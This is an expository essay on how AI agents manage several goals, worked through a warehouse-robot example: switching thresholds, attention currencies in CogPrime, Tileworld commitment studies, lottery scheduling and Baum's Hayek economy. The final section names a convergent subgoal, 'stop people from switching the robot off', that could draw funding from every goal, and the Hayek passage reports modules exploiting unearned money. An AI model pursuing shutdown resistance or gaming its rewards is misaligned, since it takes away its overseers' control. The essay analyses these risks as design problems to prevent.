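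The two mistakes are rarely equally serious. Forgetting the brake test could lead to a crash, while an unnecessary detour wastes a few seconds a trip. It therefore makes sense to exempt the few goals whose loss would be dangerous and let the rest decay. The aisle 7 goal is harder to classify because it is a safety goal that will become obsolete. The operator could protect it until a set date and have the robot ask then whether the repairs are finished. If nobody answers, the robot should keep out of the aisle and ask again the next day.

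## Why do agents switch back and forth between goals, and do thresholds help?

An agent can give every goal regular attention and still achieve very little, because it spends most of its time switching between them. This often happens because working on a goal makes it less urgent. As the warehouse robot delivers parcels, the delivery goal becomes less urgent and the battery goal more urgent, until the battery goal ranks first. The robot then heads for the charger, and after a few minutes of charging, the delivery goal ranks first again. Each switch takes time because the robot has to drive across the warehouse, load a different map and work out where it left off.

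### A threshold for two goals

A designer can reduce switching by setting a switching threshold, h, which is the lead in urgency a rival goal must have before the agent drops its current one. To see how large h has to be, suppose the robot has only two goals. Each cycle of work lowers the active goal's urgency by 2, while the idle goal's urgency rises by 1. A switch takes 3 cycles, during which the robot works on neither goal and the urgency of both rises by 1 per cycle.

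The new goal still leads by h when the switch ends, because both goals have risen equally during it. Work then changes the gap by 3 units a cycle, and the robot continues until the other goal leads by h. The gap has to move by 2h, so the robot works for 2h ÷ 3 cycles between switches.

Each working cycle lowers the combined urgency of the two goals by 1, and each switch raises it by 6. One spell of work and one switch therefore change the total by 6 − 2h/3, which is zero when h is 9.

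| Threshold h | Working cycles between switches | Share of time spent working | Change in total urgency per switch | Idle goal's wait in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40% | +4 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 67% | 0 | 12 |
| 18 | 12 | 80% | −6 | 18 |
| 27 | 18 | 86% | −12 | 24 |

When the threshold h is below 9, total urgency grows without limit, although someone reading a log would see both goals getting attention every few cycles. Above 9, the robot gradually catches up, but each goal waits longer for its turn. Raising h from 9 to 27 doubles the wait from 12 to 24 cycles. If one of the goals cannot safely wait more than 20 cycles, h can be at most 21. If it cannot safely wait more than 10, h can be at most 6, which is too low to keep urgency from growing, so no threshold meets both requirements.

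A high threshold can also keep an agent on a goal it has finished. With h at 27, the delivery goal might reach zero while the battery goal stands at 10. That 10-point lead is too small to trigger a switch, so the robot would stay with the finished delivery goal. The designer therefore needs separate rules for ending a goal. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, lists four grounds for ending one: the agent has achieved it, has achieved it well enough, has used up the time allowed, or has tried a set of methods without success.

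### What carries over from computer memory

The word thrashing comes from the study of computer memory. Computers of the 1960s often ran several programs at once, in a main memory too small to hold all of them. They divided each program into pages and kept some of the pages on a slower device, such as a magnetic drum. A program that needed a missing page had to wait for it. Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, measured the resulting loss with a simple formula:

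efficiency = 1 ÷ (1 + mT)

Here m is the chance that a program's next memory reference is to a missing page, and T is the time needed to fetch the page, measured in ordinary memory references. For a fast drum, T was about 10,000. A program that missed a page once in 100,000 references ran at 91 per cent efficiency, compared with 50 per cent at one miss in 10,000 and 9 per cent at one in 1,000.

Suppose 20 equal programs just fill the memory, and each misses a page once in 100,000 references. Together they keep about 18 processors busy. Adding one more equal program takes pages from all the others and, by Denning's reasoning, raises the chance of a miss to about 1 in 21. The 21 programs then keep only 0.04 of a processor busy. Denning notes that such calculations with averages are approximate, but the collapse did happen in practice. In a later history of virtual memory, he recalls that output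 first dropped unexpectedly when the number of programs passed a critical level, which nobody knew how to calculate.

His main remedy was to limit how many programs ran at once. He defined a program's working set as the pages it had used recently, and proposed that the computer run a program only if main memory had room for its whole working set. The other remedy was to make each fetch faster. At Carnegie-Mellon University, engineers replaced a drum with a storage device that was about ten times as fast, and the system did about ten times as much work.

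Both remedies apply to the robot. If it kept better notes on where it left off and could switch in 1 cycle instead of 3, the lowest sustainable threshold would fall from 9 to 3. The robot would still work 67 per cent of the time, but each goal would wait 4 cycles instead of 12.

The case for limiting the number of active goals is even stronger. If a third goal behaves like the other two, each working cycle still lowers the active goal's urgency by 2, but the two idle goals gain 2 between them. Work no longer reduces total urgency, and every switch adds 9, so no threshold can stop the growth. The robot has to drop a goal or get help. Dropping a goal is harder for the robot than it was for Denning, because a program removed from memory simply waits, while a battery keeps running down even when charging it is not an active goal.

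The parallel is closest in a system like CogPrime, where the attentional focus corresponds to main memory. If the focus is too small to hold the items that two goals need, work on one goal pushes out the other's items, and the system has to bring them back after each switch. A designer could then reduce thrashing by enlarging the focus, without changing the threshold.

A switch may also take longer when the agent has been away from a goal for longer. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found this effect in people in the three experiments of *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, as Hodgetts and Jones had with their puzzle. If the same is true of an agent, a high threshold is less useful than the table suggests. For example, if the longer wait at a threshold of 27 increased the time for a switch from 3 cycles to 5, the robot would work 78 per cent of the time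 instead of 86.

### The selection threshold in Psi and CogPrime

In the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory of human motivation, motives compete for control of behaviour, and the one already in control gets a bonus called the selection threshold. To take over, a rival has to beat the current motive's strength plus the bonus. When the bonus is low, the agent readily takes up passing opportunities but may finish little, and when it is high, the agent is stubborn. The bonus can change with the agent's general state. Goertzel and colleagues, who base CogPrime's motivation on Psi, suggest that anger could partly consist of one motive strongly dominating the rest, with few checks on what is happening in the background.

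CogPrime implements the threshold through currency. In each cycle, the system may pay extra to the goals that had the most currency in the previous cycle, in proportion to the selection threshold. Unlike a bonus, this payment stays in the goal's account.

In the two-goal example, suppose urgency is now a currency balance, and the robot works on whichever goal has the higher balance, with no other threshold. The system gives the leading goal b units a cycle. When the idle goal draws level, the robot starts to switch to it, and the system gives it the units instead. That goal gains 3b units during the switch. Work then reduces its lead by 3 − b units a cycle, so the robot works on it for 3b ÷ (3 − b) cycles before switching again.

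| Payment per cycle | Working cycles between switches | Share of time spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 83% |
| 3 | never switches | 100% |

A payment of 2 units is just enough for the robot to keep up with its work, and a payment of 3 produces a permanent monopoly. An ordinary threshold has no such sudden jump, since each extra unit of h adds two-thirds of a cycle to the working time, however high h already is. The payment is CogPrime's cure for thrashing, but it promotes monopolization by adding to the feedback loop in which rich goals earn more. CogPrime's rent would not correct this, because the richest item pays the same rent however large its balance grows.

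A designer can avoid the problem by adding the bonus h to the active goal's balance only when the system compares goals, without storing it in the goal's account. The system would stop adding h when the robot moves on to another goal. Goertzel and colleagues suggest the payment as one possible way to produce a selection threshold and report no tests of it, so they might well have changed the rule if they had tried it.

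### Inhibition and fatigue

Thresholds and payments both depend on work having an effect. Suppose the robot is trying to deliver a parcel through a jammed door. Despite the robot's work, the delivery goal's urgency rises by 1 a cycle, as the battery goal's does. The gap between them never changes, so the battery goal never gets far enough ahead to reach the threshold, and the robot pushes at the door until it runs out of power.

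An older idea from the study of animal behaviour deals with this case. The biologist A. R. Ludlow proposed that activities inhibit one another and that each one tires as it continues. In 1994 Bruce Blumberg, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the idea into simulated animals. In a simple version, each goal has an activity level:

activity = urgency − fatigue − (g × the rival's activity)

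If the result is negative, the system treats it as zero. The inhibition strength, g, must be greater than 1 so that two goals cannot both stay active for long.

Suppose g is 2, the delivery goal is active with an urgency of 10, and the battery goal has an urgency of 12. The delivery goal's activity is 10, which takes 20 off the battery goal's level and keeps it at zero. Inhibition acts like a threshold here, because the more urgent goal stays inactive. But if each cycle of work adds 0.5 to the delivery goal's fatigue, then after eight cycles its activity has fallen to 6 and the inhibition to 12. On the ninth cycle the battery goal becomes active and begins to inhibit the delivery goal, which quickly drops to zero. The robot leaves the jammed door even though neither urgency has changed. While the delivery goal is idle, its fatigue wears off.

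Fatigue works like ageing, except that it lowers the priority of the running goal instead of raising that of the waiting one. But fatigue also builds up during useful work, so the robot might turn back with its parcel just two metres from the customer. The designer would probably want fatigue to build up more slowly while the robot is making progress.

Brains seem to have their own protection against dithering, or rapid switching between closely matched options. Girard's *Basal ganglia model embedded in a robot* describes a robot that had to "survive" in a laboratory using a simulation of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that may select actions. Compared with a simple rule that always picks the strongest option, the model avoided dithering and saved energy, partly because feedback loops helped it persist with its chosen action.

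In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson argues that hormones and other chemical signals do a similar job for an animal's high-level goals. The chemical states behind drives and emotions last longer than the electrical signals that control individual movements, so an animal that has started looking for food tends to keep looking. Bryson suggests that higher animals still use this ancient way of selecting behaviour because it helps them persist.

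### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How persistent an agent should be depends on how quickly its world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulation for studying such questions. An agent moves around a grid and fills holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered their plans. Bold agents finished a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the score it could have achieved. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering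 plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that their target hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to keep itself supplied with fuel. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest worlds, scores varied so much by luck that the difference could have been chance, and in the fastest, both agents failed at almost everything. Commitment helped most at middling rates of change, but beyond a certain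 level, more commitment made no difference.

Pollack's results look more favourable to commitment than Kinny and Georgeff's, but the committed agents differed. Pollack's agent filtered out options that conflicted with its current plan unless they looked important enough to trigger an override, so it could ignore small opportunities without missing large ones. For the robot, this would mean a high switching threshold with a list of exceptions.

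A designer who does not know how fast the world will change can let the agent work out its own level of commitment. In the version by Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, the agent heads for one hole at a time and carries on as long as:

distance to the chosen hole < average distance to a location on the grid ÷ expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered

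For example, if the average distance is 8 steps and the agent expects that 2 new holes have opened, the limit is 8/2 = 4 steps, so it keeps going towards a hole 3 steps away. If it expects 4 new holes, the limit falls to 2 and it reconsiders. An agent near its target is therefore harder to distract, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same throughout a delivery.

Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent against bold and cautious ones at rates of change from 1 to 80. With no planning time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28 and lost to it at higher rates, while the adaptive agent beat both at every rate. Since planning took no time, the cautious agent probably lost at lower rates because it changed targets. When planning took 4 time steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one, with far fewer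 moves.

These results support flexible commitment, but the test conditions were favorable. Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent accurate, unchanging statistics on how often holes appeared and disappeared. A warehouse robot would have to estimate how often urgent orders come in, and its estimate would be wrong on the first day of a sale. The holes were also interchangeable, unlike parcels and brake tests.

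### Interrupts and insistent motives

Committing to one goal is dangerous if an emergency can't interrupt it. Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, considered how a mind that does roughly one thing at a time could serve many needs. It could put goals in a queue, or give each one a fixed place in a repeating cycle. A queue works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each joins the queue well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for instance, has to start early enough to leave time to find food.

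Some needs cannot wait in a queue, so Simon added an interrupt system. A noticing process runs almost continuously alongside the main work and can interrupt it. The process responds to sudden events such as loud noises, to bodily needs, and to alarming thoughts. Each drive has a threshold at which it becomes urgent enough to interrupt the main work.

This threshold depends on how strong the need is, not on how far it exceeds a rival. If a full battery lasts 400 cycles and the charger is up to 60 cycles away, the robot has to set off with at least 15 per cent of its charge left, or about 16 per cent if the switch takes 3 more cycles. An interrupt at that level works even when the delivery goal is also very urgent, whereas a threshold based on the battery goal's lead might delay the robot until it could no longer reach the charger.

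The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin developed the idea of interruption further in the 1990s. In their theory, a filter protects the agent's deliberate thinking from new motives. Each motive has an insistence, which is its power to get through the filter. The agent has to estimate insistence quickly and crudely, because careful assessment would use the attention the filter is meant to save, so the filter will sometimes let through a trivial motive or stop an important one.

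An agent partly loses control of its attention when its decisions have no effect on a motive's insistence. Suppose a faulty sensor gives the robot's brake goal an insistence of 80, and the filter stops anything below 60. The robot spends 2 cycles considering the alarm, finds that it has just tested the brakes, and decides to carry on with its delivery. Five cycles later, the same alarm passes the filter again. A switching threshold doesn't help, because the robot never switches goals. It still loses 2 of every 7 cycles, or 29 per cent of its time, to considering the alarm.

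Raising the filter to 90 would block the false alarm, but it would also block a fire alarm at 85. It would be better if an agent that postpones a motive also lowered its insistence for a while, like pressing a snooze button. The snooze should end early if something new happens, such as a second sensor reporting the same fault.

Sloman and Beaudoin used the theory mainly to explain human emotion. In *Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka use infatuation as a clear example of this loss of control, and quote Romeo asking Benvolio to teach him how to "forget to think". Beaudoin and Sloman had earlier worked with Ian Wright on a similar account of grief. According to luccogzest, in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, that account showed what kind of information-processing system a mind must be to have such experiences. This makes the theory a plausible explanation, but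 it does not measure how often the mechanism operates in people. Sloman had argued since 1981 that robots would have comparable states even if nobody built emotions into them, because they would need ways of handling many motives at once.

### Choosing a goal and being engaged in it

A threshold can vary. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues propose in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) that people value things differently before and after they commit to a goal. While they are choosing, they weigh costs and benefits carefully, which can make choosing feel like a chore. Once they are engaged, progress towards the goal matters most. Steady progress releases dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that reinforces whatever the person is doing, which may be why people on aeroplanes play solitaire for hours.

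O'Reilly and colleagues think the change is useful because a person who second-guessed every decision would never give any course of action a fair trial. It therefore makes sense to wait until the next point of choice before reassessing. A persistent lack of progress can prompt an earlier reassessment, and people then tend to try another plan before they give up the goal.

The theory explains some familiar behaviour. For example, *When do we experience effort?* describes a person with a whole day to finish a manuscript who spends the first forty-five minutes on emails, a bill and another cup of tea, then works with great focus until evening. But O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that their starting observations from daily life are anecdotal. Their computer model demonstrates that the mechanism can work, but doesn't show that the brain uses it.

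The distinction suggests that the robot should have a threshold of zero while it is choosing and a high one after it has picked up a parcel. During the delivery, it would check only whether it was getting closer to the customer. If it got no closer for 10 cycles, it would try another route, and if that failed too, it would go back to choosing. It would still need an interrupt for the battery, because an engaged agent largely ignores its other goals.

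Regularly raising and lowering attention can also be the best policy. *Attention When You Need* (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) calculates how an agent should watch for a signal when attention carries a penalty. At each step, the agent chooses a level of attention, *a*. Its observation is correct with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 50 per cent when *a* = 0, 88 per cent when *a* = 2 and 98 per cent when *a* = 4. The penalty is proportional to *a* raised to some power.

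When the cost is linear (a power of 1), one look at level 4 costs the same as two looks at level 2. The agent does best to ignore the signal most of the time and take one good look at regular intervals. It should look more often if signals are brief or frequent, or if catching one is worth more. When the cost is quadratic, the single look at level 4 costs twice as much as the two weaker looks. The agent then does better to start with a weak look and increase its attention only if the evidence builds up. Matthew and colleagues found that the best pattern changed at a power of about 1.7.

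The result comes from a study of attention to a single signal, not of switching between goals, so a designer cannot use it to set h. But it does mean an operator cannot diagnose thrashing from alternation alone. If the robot leaves its deliveries every 1,000 cycles to check its brakes, and each switch takes 3 cycles, it loses 6 cycles to switching there and back, or 0.6 per cent of its time. With two goals and a threshold of 3, it loses 60 per cent.

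## What makes importance inflate?

A switching threshold of 9 units works only as long as a unit of importance keeps its value. If every balance and payment grew tenfold, a rival goal would build up a lead of 9 units about ten times as fast, and the robot would start thrashing again. Importance inflation has three main causes. The system may create new currency, goals may promise more currency than they have, or the programs that rate importance may give higher and higher scores.

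### New currency

An economy gains currency whenever its bank pays out more than it collects. A bug can cause this, but so can an ordinary feature. CogPrime's selection threshold, for instance, works by paying extra to the richest goals. If the bank creates 2 new units a cycle for these payments, a supply of 100 units will double in 50 cycles.

If every balance grew by the same percentage, each goal would keep its share. But a goal with a fixed balance loses share as the supply grows, and any rule that uses a fixed number of units stops working as intended. Suppose the warehouse robot's brake-test goal has a fixed 10 units out of 100, and another 50 items share the remaining 90. The richest of these has 20 units, the second has 10, and the *n*th has 20 ÷ *n*. Items with at least 4 units are in the attentional focus. The supply then grows by 5 per cent a cycle, and all the new currency goes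 to the other 50 items, in proportion to what they already hold.

| Cycle | Total currency | Brake goal's share | Brake goal's rank | Items in the focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | joint 2nd | 6 |
| 14 | 198 | 5.1% | 5th | 11 |
| 28 | 392 | 2.6% | 9th | 22 |
| 42 | 776 | 1.3% | 18th | 43 |

If the items in the focus share the processing equally, the brake goal's portion falls from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent, even though the goal never loses a unit or its place in the focus.

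A designer could keep the focus small by admitting only the six richest items, but the brake goal would then drop out at cycle 22. It needs a balance that grows with the supply, such as 10 per cent of the total instead of 10 units.

The rent rule that Ikle’ and colleagues published could speed up this kind of inflation. It sets the base rent by dividing recent wages by the number of items in the focus. If the focus grew from 6 items to 43 and wages stayed the same, the base rent would fall to about a seventh. The bank would collect much less while paying out as much as before, so the supply would grow faster until another rule stopped it.

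### Promises with too little money behind them

CogPrime conserves currency but not promises. A goal with 10 units may promise all 10 to each of two alternative subgoals, and each subgoal may then do the same with two alternatives of its own. Promises total 40 units at the second level, 80 at the third and 320 at the fifth, all backed by the same 10 units of currency.

These promises affect what the agent does. Goertzel and colleagues measure how much an item counts as a goal by the promises it holds, and the program that chooses what to run favors goals with large promises if they seem feasible.

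Suppose the 32 subgoals on the fifth level are different delivery routes that all begin at the loading-bay door. The subgoal of opening the door is promised 2 of each route's 10 units, for a total of 64. The brake test has a single parent with 10 units, so its total is 10. If the two are equally feasible, opening the door ranks far above the brake test, although the robot will take only one route and only 2 of the 64 promised units will be transferred.

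The designer could correct the ranking by multiplying each promised value by the chance that the robot will take the action it depends on. If the robot is equally likely to take any of the 32 routes, the door's 64 units fall to 2, while the brake test keeps its 10 if the robot is certain to run it.

The book's own safeguards also limit the damage, most importantly by making each procedure pay for its running time in real currency. However many promises the delivery goal's subgoals hold, together they can't buy more than 10 units of work. Unbacked promises can therefore distort the order of the robot's actions, but they can't increase the total work it pays for.

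A goal can also withdraw a promise at any time. In the example, only 5 of the 62 promises between the delivery goal and the fifth level lie on the path to the chosen route. The other 57 are out of date as soon as the robot commits to that route, and they keep distorting the ranking until the system cancels them. Withdrawal can also interrupt useful work. If two goals rely on the same running procedure and the one paying for it withdraws, the procedure has to get its money from the other.

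The third safeguard is the joint limit on promises to subgoals that a goal needs together. If every goal in the example needed both of its subgoals, promises at the fifth level would total no more than 10 units, so only alternative subgoals cause inflation. But CogPrime generally issues these promises before it checks whether the subgoals fit within the limit. If collecting a parcel takes 7 units and delivering it takes 6, a joint limit of 10 makes the plan impossible, yet both subgoals may hold promises until CogPrime checks.

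The total currency in the robot's log would remain at 100 throughout. To detect this kind of inflation, an operator would have to compare the promises with the currency behind them. A ratio of 1 means the promises are fully backed, and at the fifth level of the example the ratio is 32.

### Scores that creep upwards

Importance can also lose its meaning even when the supply of money is steady and every promise has backing. In CogPrime, wages depend on the scores, called stimulus, that MindAgents give to items. If a developer raises one MindAgent's scores, the items it uses will earn higher wages, and developers of other MindAgents may respond by raising their scores too.

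Under the rent rule, doubling every score doubles both wages and the base rent, so the total currency hardly changes. But an item that no MindAgent has rated recently pays twice the rent and earns no more than before. The brake goal could lose its currency this way without the total showing any inflation.

Many systems avoid unlimited scores by using a fixed scale, as Eurisko did with its worth ratings from 0 to 1000. Rising scores then bunch together at the top. For example, three goals might have scores of 2, 4 and 8 out of 10. Doubling the scores gives 4, 8 and 10, and doubling them again gives 8, 10 and 10. The top goal's share of the total falls from 57 per cent to 45 and then to 36, although nothing about the goals has changed.

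Dividing each score by the total corrects a uniform rise, but it can't recover differences that were lost when scores reached the top of the scale. It is safer to give each rating program, including any language model that scores importance, a fixed number of points to hand out per cycle, so that it has to give one goal fewer points to give another more.

### Baum's market for programs

The best experimental evidence for conserving currency comes from Hayek, a system the computer scientist Eric Baum developed in the 1990s. Hayek is a population of small programs, or modules, that learn to solve a puzzle by buying and selling control of it. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum gives three advantages of using prices. The price of using a module comes to estimate the future reward from doing so, the market automatically picks the module with the highest estimate,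 and a new module can enter only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe a later version. Each module has its own wealth, and the system holds a series of auctions:

1. Every module simulates what it would do to the puzzle and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate or all its wealth, whichever is smaller.
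2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The new winner carries out its moves and collects any reward from the puzzle.
4. It then sells control to the winner of the next auction.

Suppose three modules win in turn, with bids of 3, 5 and 8, and the third finishes the puzzle for a reward of 10. The first module pays 3 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives 10. Their profits of 2, 3 and 2 add up to 7, the reward minus the first bid. The first bid leaves the economy because there is no earlier winner to receive it. The payments between modules cancel out, so as a group they can profit only by earning rewards from the puzzle.

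Creating money breaks this link. If the system created 5 units for every new module, a badly designed one might bid all 5 for a hopeless position, and the seller would profit even though the puzzle was no closer to being solved. In Hayek, a new module's starting money therefore comes from its parent, an existing module that has become rich enough to produce a mutated copy of itself. The parent receives about a tenth of the copy's profits, and the system deletes modules whose wealth falls below their starting sum.

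Baum also required property rights, so everything in the economy had to have an owner. The winner of an auction owns the whole puzzle, and only the owner may change it. An owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In Holland's classifier systems, by contrast, the rules active when a reward arrives usually share it, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action makes things worse.

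Baum and Durdanovic tried breaking these rules. When they let money enter from outside, the modules immediately learned to exploit it and stopped cooperating to solve puzzles. Bugs in the code had the same effect more than once. When a tax on computation drained money too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random modules. When they chose the winner of each auction at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks.

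The normal system did far better. It had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks, and it earned a reward only if it completed the copy and declared that it had finished. In the best run, after about a week of training, Hayek solved almost 90 per cent of problems with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of modules acted in sequence before the puzzle gave any reward.

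This version used a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, Hayek solved stacks of about 50 blocks. For comparison, Baum and Durdanovic trained a neural network on a much simpler form of the problem, in which it did not have to recognise when it had finished. The network got up to about 8 blocks with the function and 4 without it.

A random draw is less risky in lottery scheduling, which uses one to protect poor goals from starvation, than in Hayek, where it failed. Hayek's modules all work on the same puzzle and the winner changes it, so a bad choice can undo the work of a hundred earlier modules. In lottery scheduling, a goal that wins a slice of processor time usually leaves its rivals' work intact. The danger would return if the robot used a lottery to decide which goal controls its wheels, because the mapping goal might win control halfway through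 a delivery.

These experiments are strong evidence that modules will exploit any way of getting money without doing useful work. They are weaker evidence about how several goals should share an economy, because all of Hayek's modules worked towards one kind of reward. A module that tested brakes and never earned anything would slowly lose its money to the tax, and Hayek would delete it. Baum and Durdanovic also give a figure for only one of the broken versions, the random draw.

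Hayek's money supply was not fixed either. Rewards added money, while taxes and first bids removed it. Only payments between modules had to balance, so the economy could grow when it solved harder problems.

### Currencies that contain inflation

A designer can allow some goals to create currency without letting them devalue everyone else's. Waldspurger and Weihl built this into lottery scheduling by letting each group of programs issue tickets in a currency of its own. A fixed number of base tickets stands behind each currency, and the draw takes place in base tickets. Petrou, Milford and Gibson (1999), in *Implementing Lottery Scheduling*, give the conversion:

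value in base tickets = tickets held × (base tickets behind the currency ÷ active tickets in that currency)

Suppose the robot has 100 base tickets, with 60 backing a delivery currency and 40 backing a maintenance currency. The delivery group has issued 300 of its own tickets, so each is worth 60 ÷ 300, or 0.2 base tickets. It then issues another 300 for a new goal, handling express orders, and each delivery ticket drops to 0.1 base tickets.

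| Goal | Tickets in its group's currency | Base value before | Base value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan routes | 200 delivery | 40 | 20 |
| Scan parcels | 100 delivery | 20 | 10 |
| Handle express orders | 300 delivery (new) | – | 30 |
| Charge the battery | 75 maintenance | 30 | 30 |
| Test the brakes | 25 maintenance | 10 | 10 |

The new tickets dilute only the tickets held by the delivery goals. If the delivery group had been able to issue 60 new base tickets instead, the brake test's share of the draw would have fallen from 10 per cent to about 6.

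Inflation can even be useful inside a group. For instance, each simulation in a group can set its own number of tickets in proportion to the square of its remaining error. A new simulation then gets a large share of the processor, which shrinks as its results improve. This works when the simulations serve a common purpose and none reports more error than it has.

The protection does not cover goals within the same group. If the maintenance group issues 300 tickets for cleaning, the brake test's 25 tickets will be worth 2.5 base tickets instead of 10. A goal that must not lose its share therefore needs its own currency. Only active tickets count, so a group's share is not wasted when some of its goals are idle. While the battery needs no attention, the brake test's tickets are worth all 40 of the group's base tickets.

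Petrou and colleagues point out that lowering a job's tickets in a system with ticket currencies mainly benefits the same user's other jobs, whereas lowering a job's priority on a Unix system helps everyone else on the machine. If the robot's delivery group cut the tickets for express orders, the freed attention would go to planning routes and scanning parcels, and the brake test would gain nothing.

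Petrou and colleagues ran their modified lottery scheduler continuously for a year and a half on two production servers and a personal computer. For programs that mainly needed processor time, the amount of work done was within 1 per cent of the standard scheduler's in all but one test. Their first, simpler version had made interactive programs noticeably jerky, so they had the scheduler temporarily change the number of tickets a program effectively held. For example, if a program with 10 tickets overran its time slice by 25 per cent, the scheduler might count them as 8. The adjustment ended the next time that program won a draw, so it could not build up into lasting inflation.

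### A fixed supply or a managed one?

The simplest way to prevent inflation from new currency is to fix the supply. If the supply is 100 units, 10 units are always a tenth of the total, and an operator can detect a leak or a bug by checking whether the balances still add up to 100.

But a fixed supply causes trouble when the number of items changes. If the robot's memory grows from 51 items to 5,100, the average balance falls from about 2 units to 0.02. With a cut-off of 4 units, the focus can never hold more than 25 items, even if the work requires more. Goals also can't all become more urgent at once. If the robot has a low battery, overdue brakes and a queue of parcels, the bank can only divide the same 100 units differently.

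The economy that Ikle’ and colleagues designed is a compromise. Its currency supply normally stays constant, but a controller can inflate or deflate it. For instance, the controller could add currency as the memory grows to keep the average balance at 2 units.

This makes the controller a point of failure for the whole economy. If it creates money for every new item, a faulty program that fills the memory with useless items will inflate the currency. Hayek's modules learned to exploit accidental sources of money, and items in a goal economy might do the same if the system favours those that earn the most.

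Mistakes are also hard to reverse. If the controller detects the 5 per cent inflation only at cycle 28, the total will already have reached 392 units. To return to 100 in one step, a flat tax would take 5.7 units from each of the 51 items and push 36 of them below zero. A proportional tax would avoid this, but it would leave the brake goal with 2.6 units instead of its original 10, because it preserves the shares that inflation produced.

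A limit on how fast the supply can change gives an operator more time to notice a mistake. If the supply grows by 5 per cent a cycle, a goal with a fixed balance loses half its share in about 14 cycles. At 0.1 per cent, the same loss takes about 693 cycles. The limit has to be in protected code, like the part of Eurisko that Lenat prevented its heuristics from changing.

It makes sense for an agent like the robot to use both kinds of supply. The designer's top-level goals could have fixed numbers of base tickets, while subgoals and memories use separate currencies that the controller manages. If the controller created too much money for route memories, the brake goal's share would stay the same. CogPrime has no such boundary, because its goals and memories use the same short-term currency.

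Fixed base tickets would still be too rigid when the battery is at 4 per cent and charging needs most of the robot's attention for a while. An interrupt could send the robot to the charger in that case, so the controller would not need the power to issue base tickets.

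## Can the designer lose control of what the system pursues?

Fixed base tickets can guarantee each top-level goal a share of attention, but they do not control how the agent uses that share. The agent pursues these goals through subgoals that it works out for itself. In their book on CogPrime, Goertzel and colleagues warn that a subgoal can come to act as a top-level goal even though the designer never listed it as one. They say this can happen when several top-level goals fund the same subgoal, or when the system forgets why it adopted a subgoal and continues to fund it after the reason has lapsed.

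### A subgoal with several funders

A robot might have three top-level goals: delivering parcels, mapping aisles and maintaining itself. All three need power, so each would pass half its currency to the subgoal "obtain more batteries".

| Goal | Before funding | After funding |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 30 | 15 |
| Map aisles | 30 | 15 |
| Stay in working order | 40 | 20 |
| Obtain more batteries | 0 | 50 |

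The battery subgoal now holds more currency than any top-level goal had at the start, and as much as all three have left combined. Each transfer was reasonable, but nobody decided that the subgoal should get half the robot's currency.

This might still be the right division if the robot's only battery is about to fail. But each top-level goal contributes as though it were the only contributor. If a battery takes 12 units of work to obtain, any one of the three contributions would have been enough. The system could instead add up the contributions and take only the 12 units needed, drawing from each goal in proportion to its contribution: 3.6, 3.6 and 4.8 units. The top-level goals would keep the other 38 units.

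Shared funding works only if the subgoal can be completed. In CogPrime, a goal generally stops funding a subgoal once the system has achieved that subgoal. The robot completes "obtain one spare battery" when it gets the first battery, but it can pursue "obtain more batteries" indefinitely.

Some subgoals are likely to attract money from many goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) calls a subgoal convergent if it serves many different goals. His examples include improving oneself, satisfying curiosity and preserving one's current goals. He argues that a convergent subgoal has no special power over the goals it serves. In an attention economy, however, it has an advantage, because every goal it seems to serve might fund it. Batteries are a mild example, but "stop people from switching the robot off" could draw money from the same three goals.

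### A subgoal that outlives its reason

Suppose the robot began collecting batteries because its old one ran down by mid-afternoon. An operator then fits a new battery that lasts all day. The system has deleted its records of the afternoon failures but kept the conclusion it drew from them, that more batteries lead to more deliveries, so the subgoal keeps taking currency from goals it no longer helps.

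Goertzel and colleagues regard the designer losing control of what the system pursues as obviously very bad, but they think suitable settings can prevent it. The system would have to put enough effort into checking the inferences behind its subgoals and keeping them up to date.

How quickly the system responds to a change depends on how it weighs evidence. Suppose spare batteries were useful in 90 of 100 past cases, and the system will stop funding them when its estimate of how often they are useful falls below 50 per cent. If they are now never useful and the system counts every case equally, it needs 81 new cases before it stops. If it weights each new case at 10 per cent and its previous estimate at 90, it needs only six. But a system that updates this fast may also stop funding brake tests after a short run in which they find nothing.

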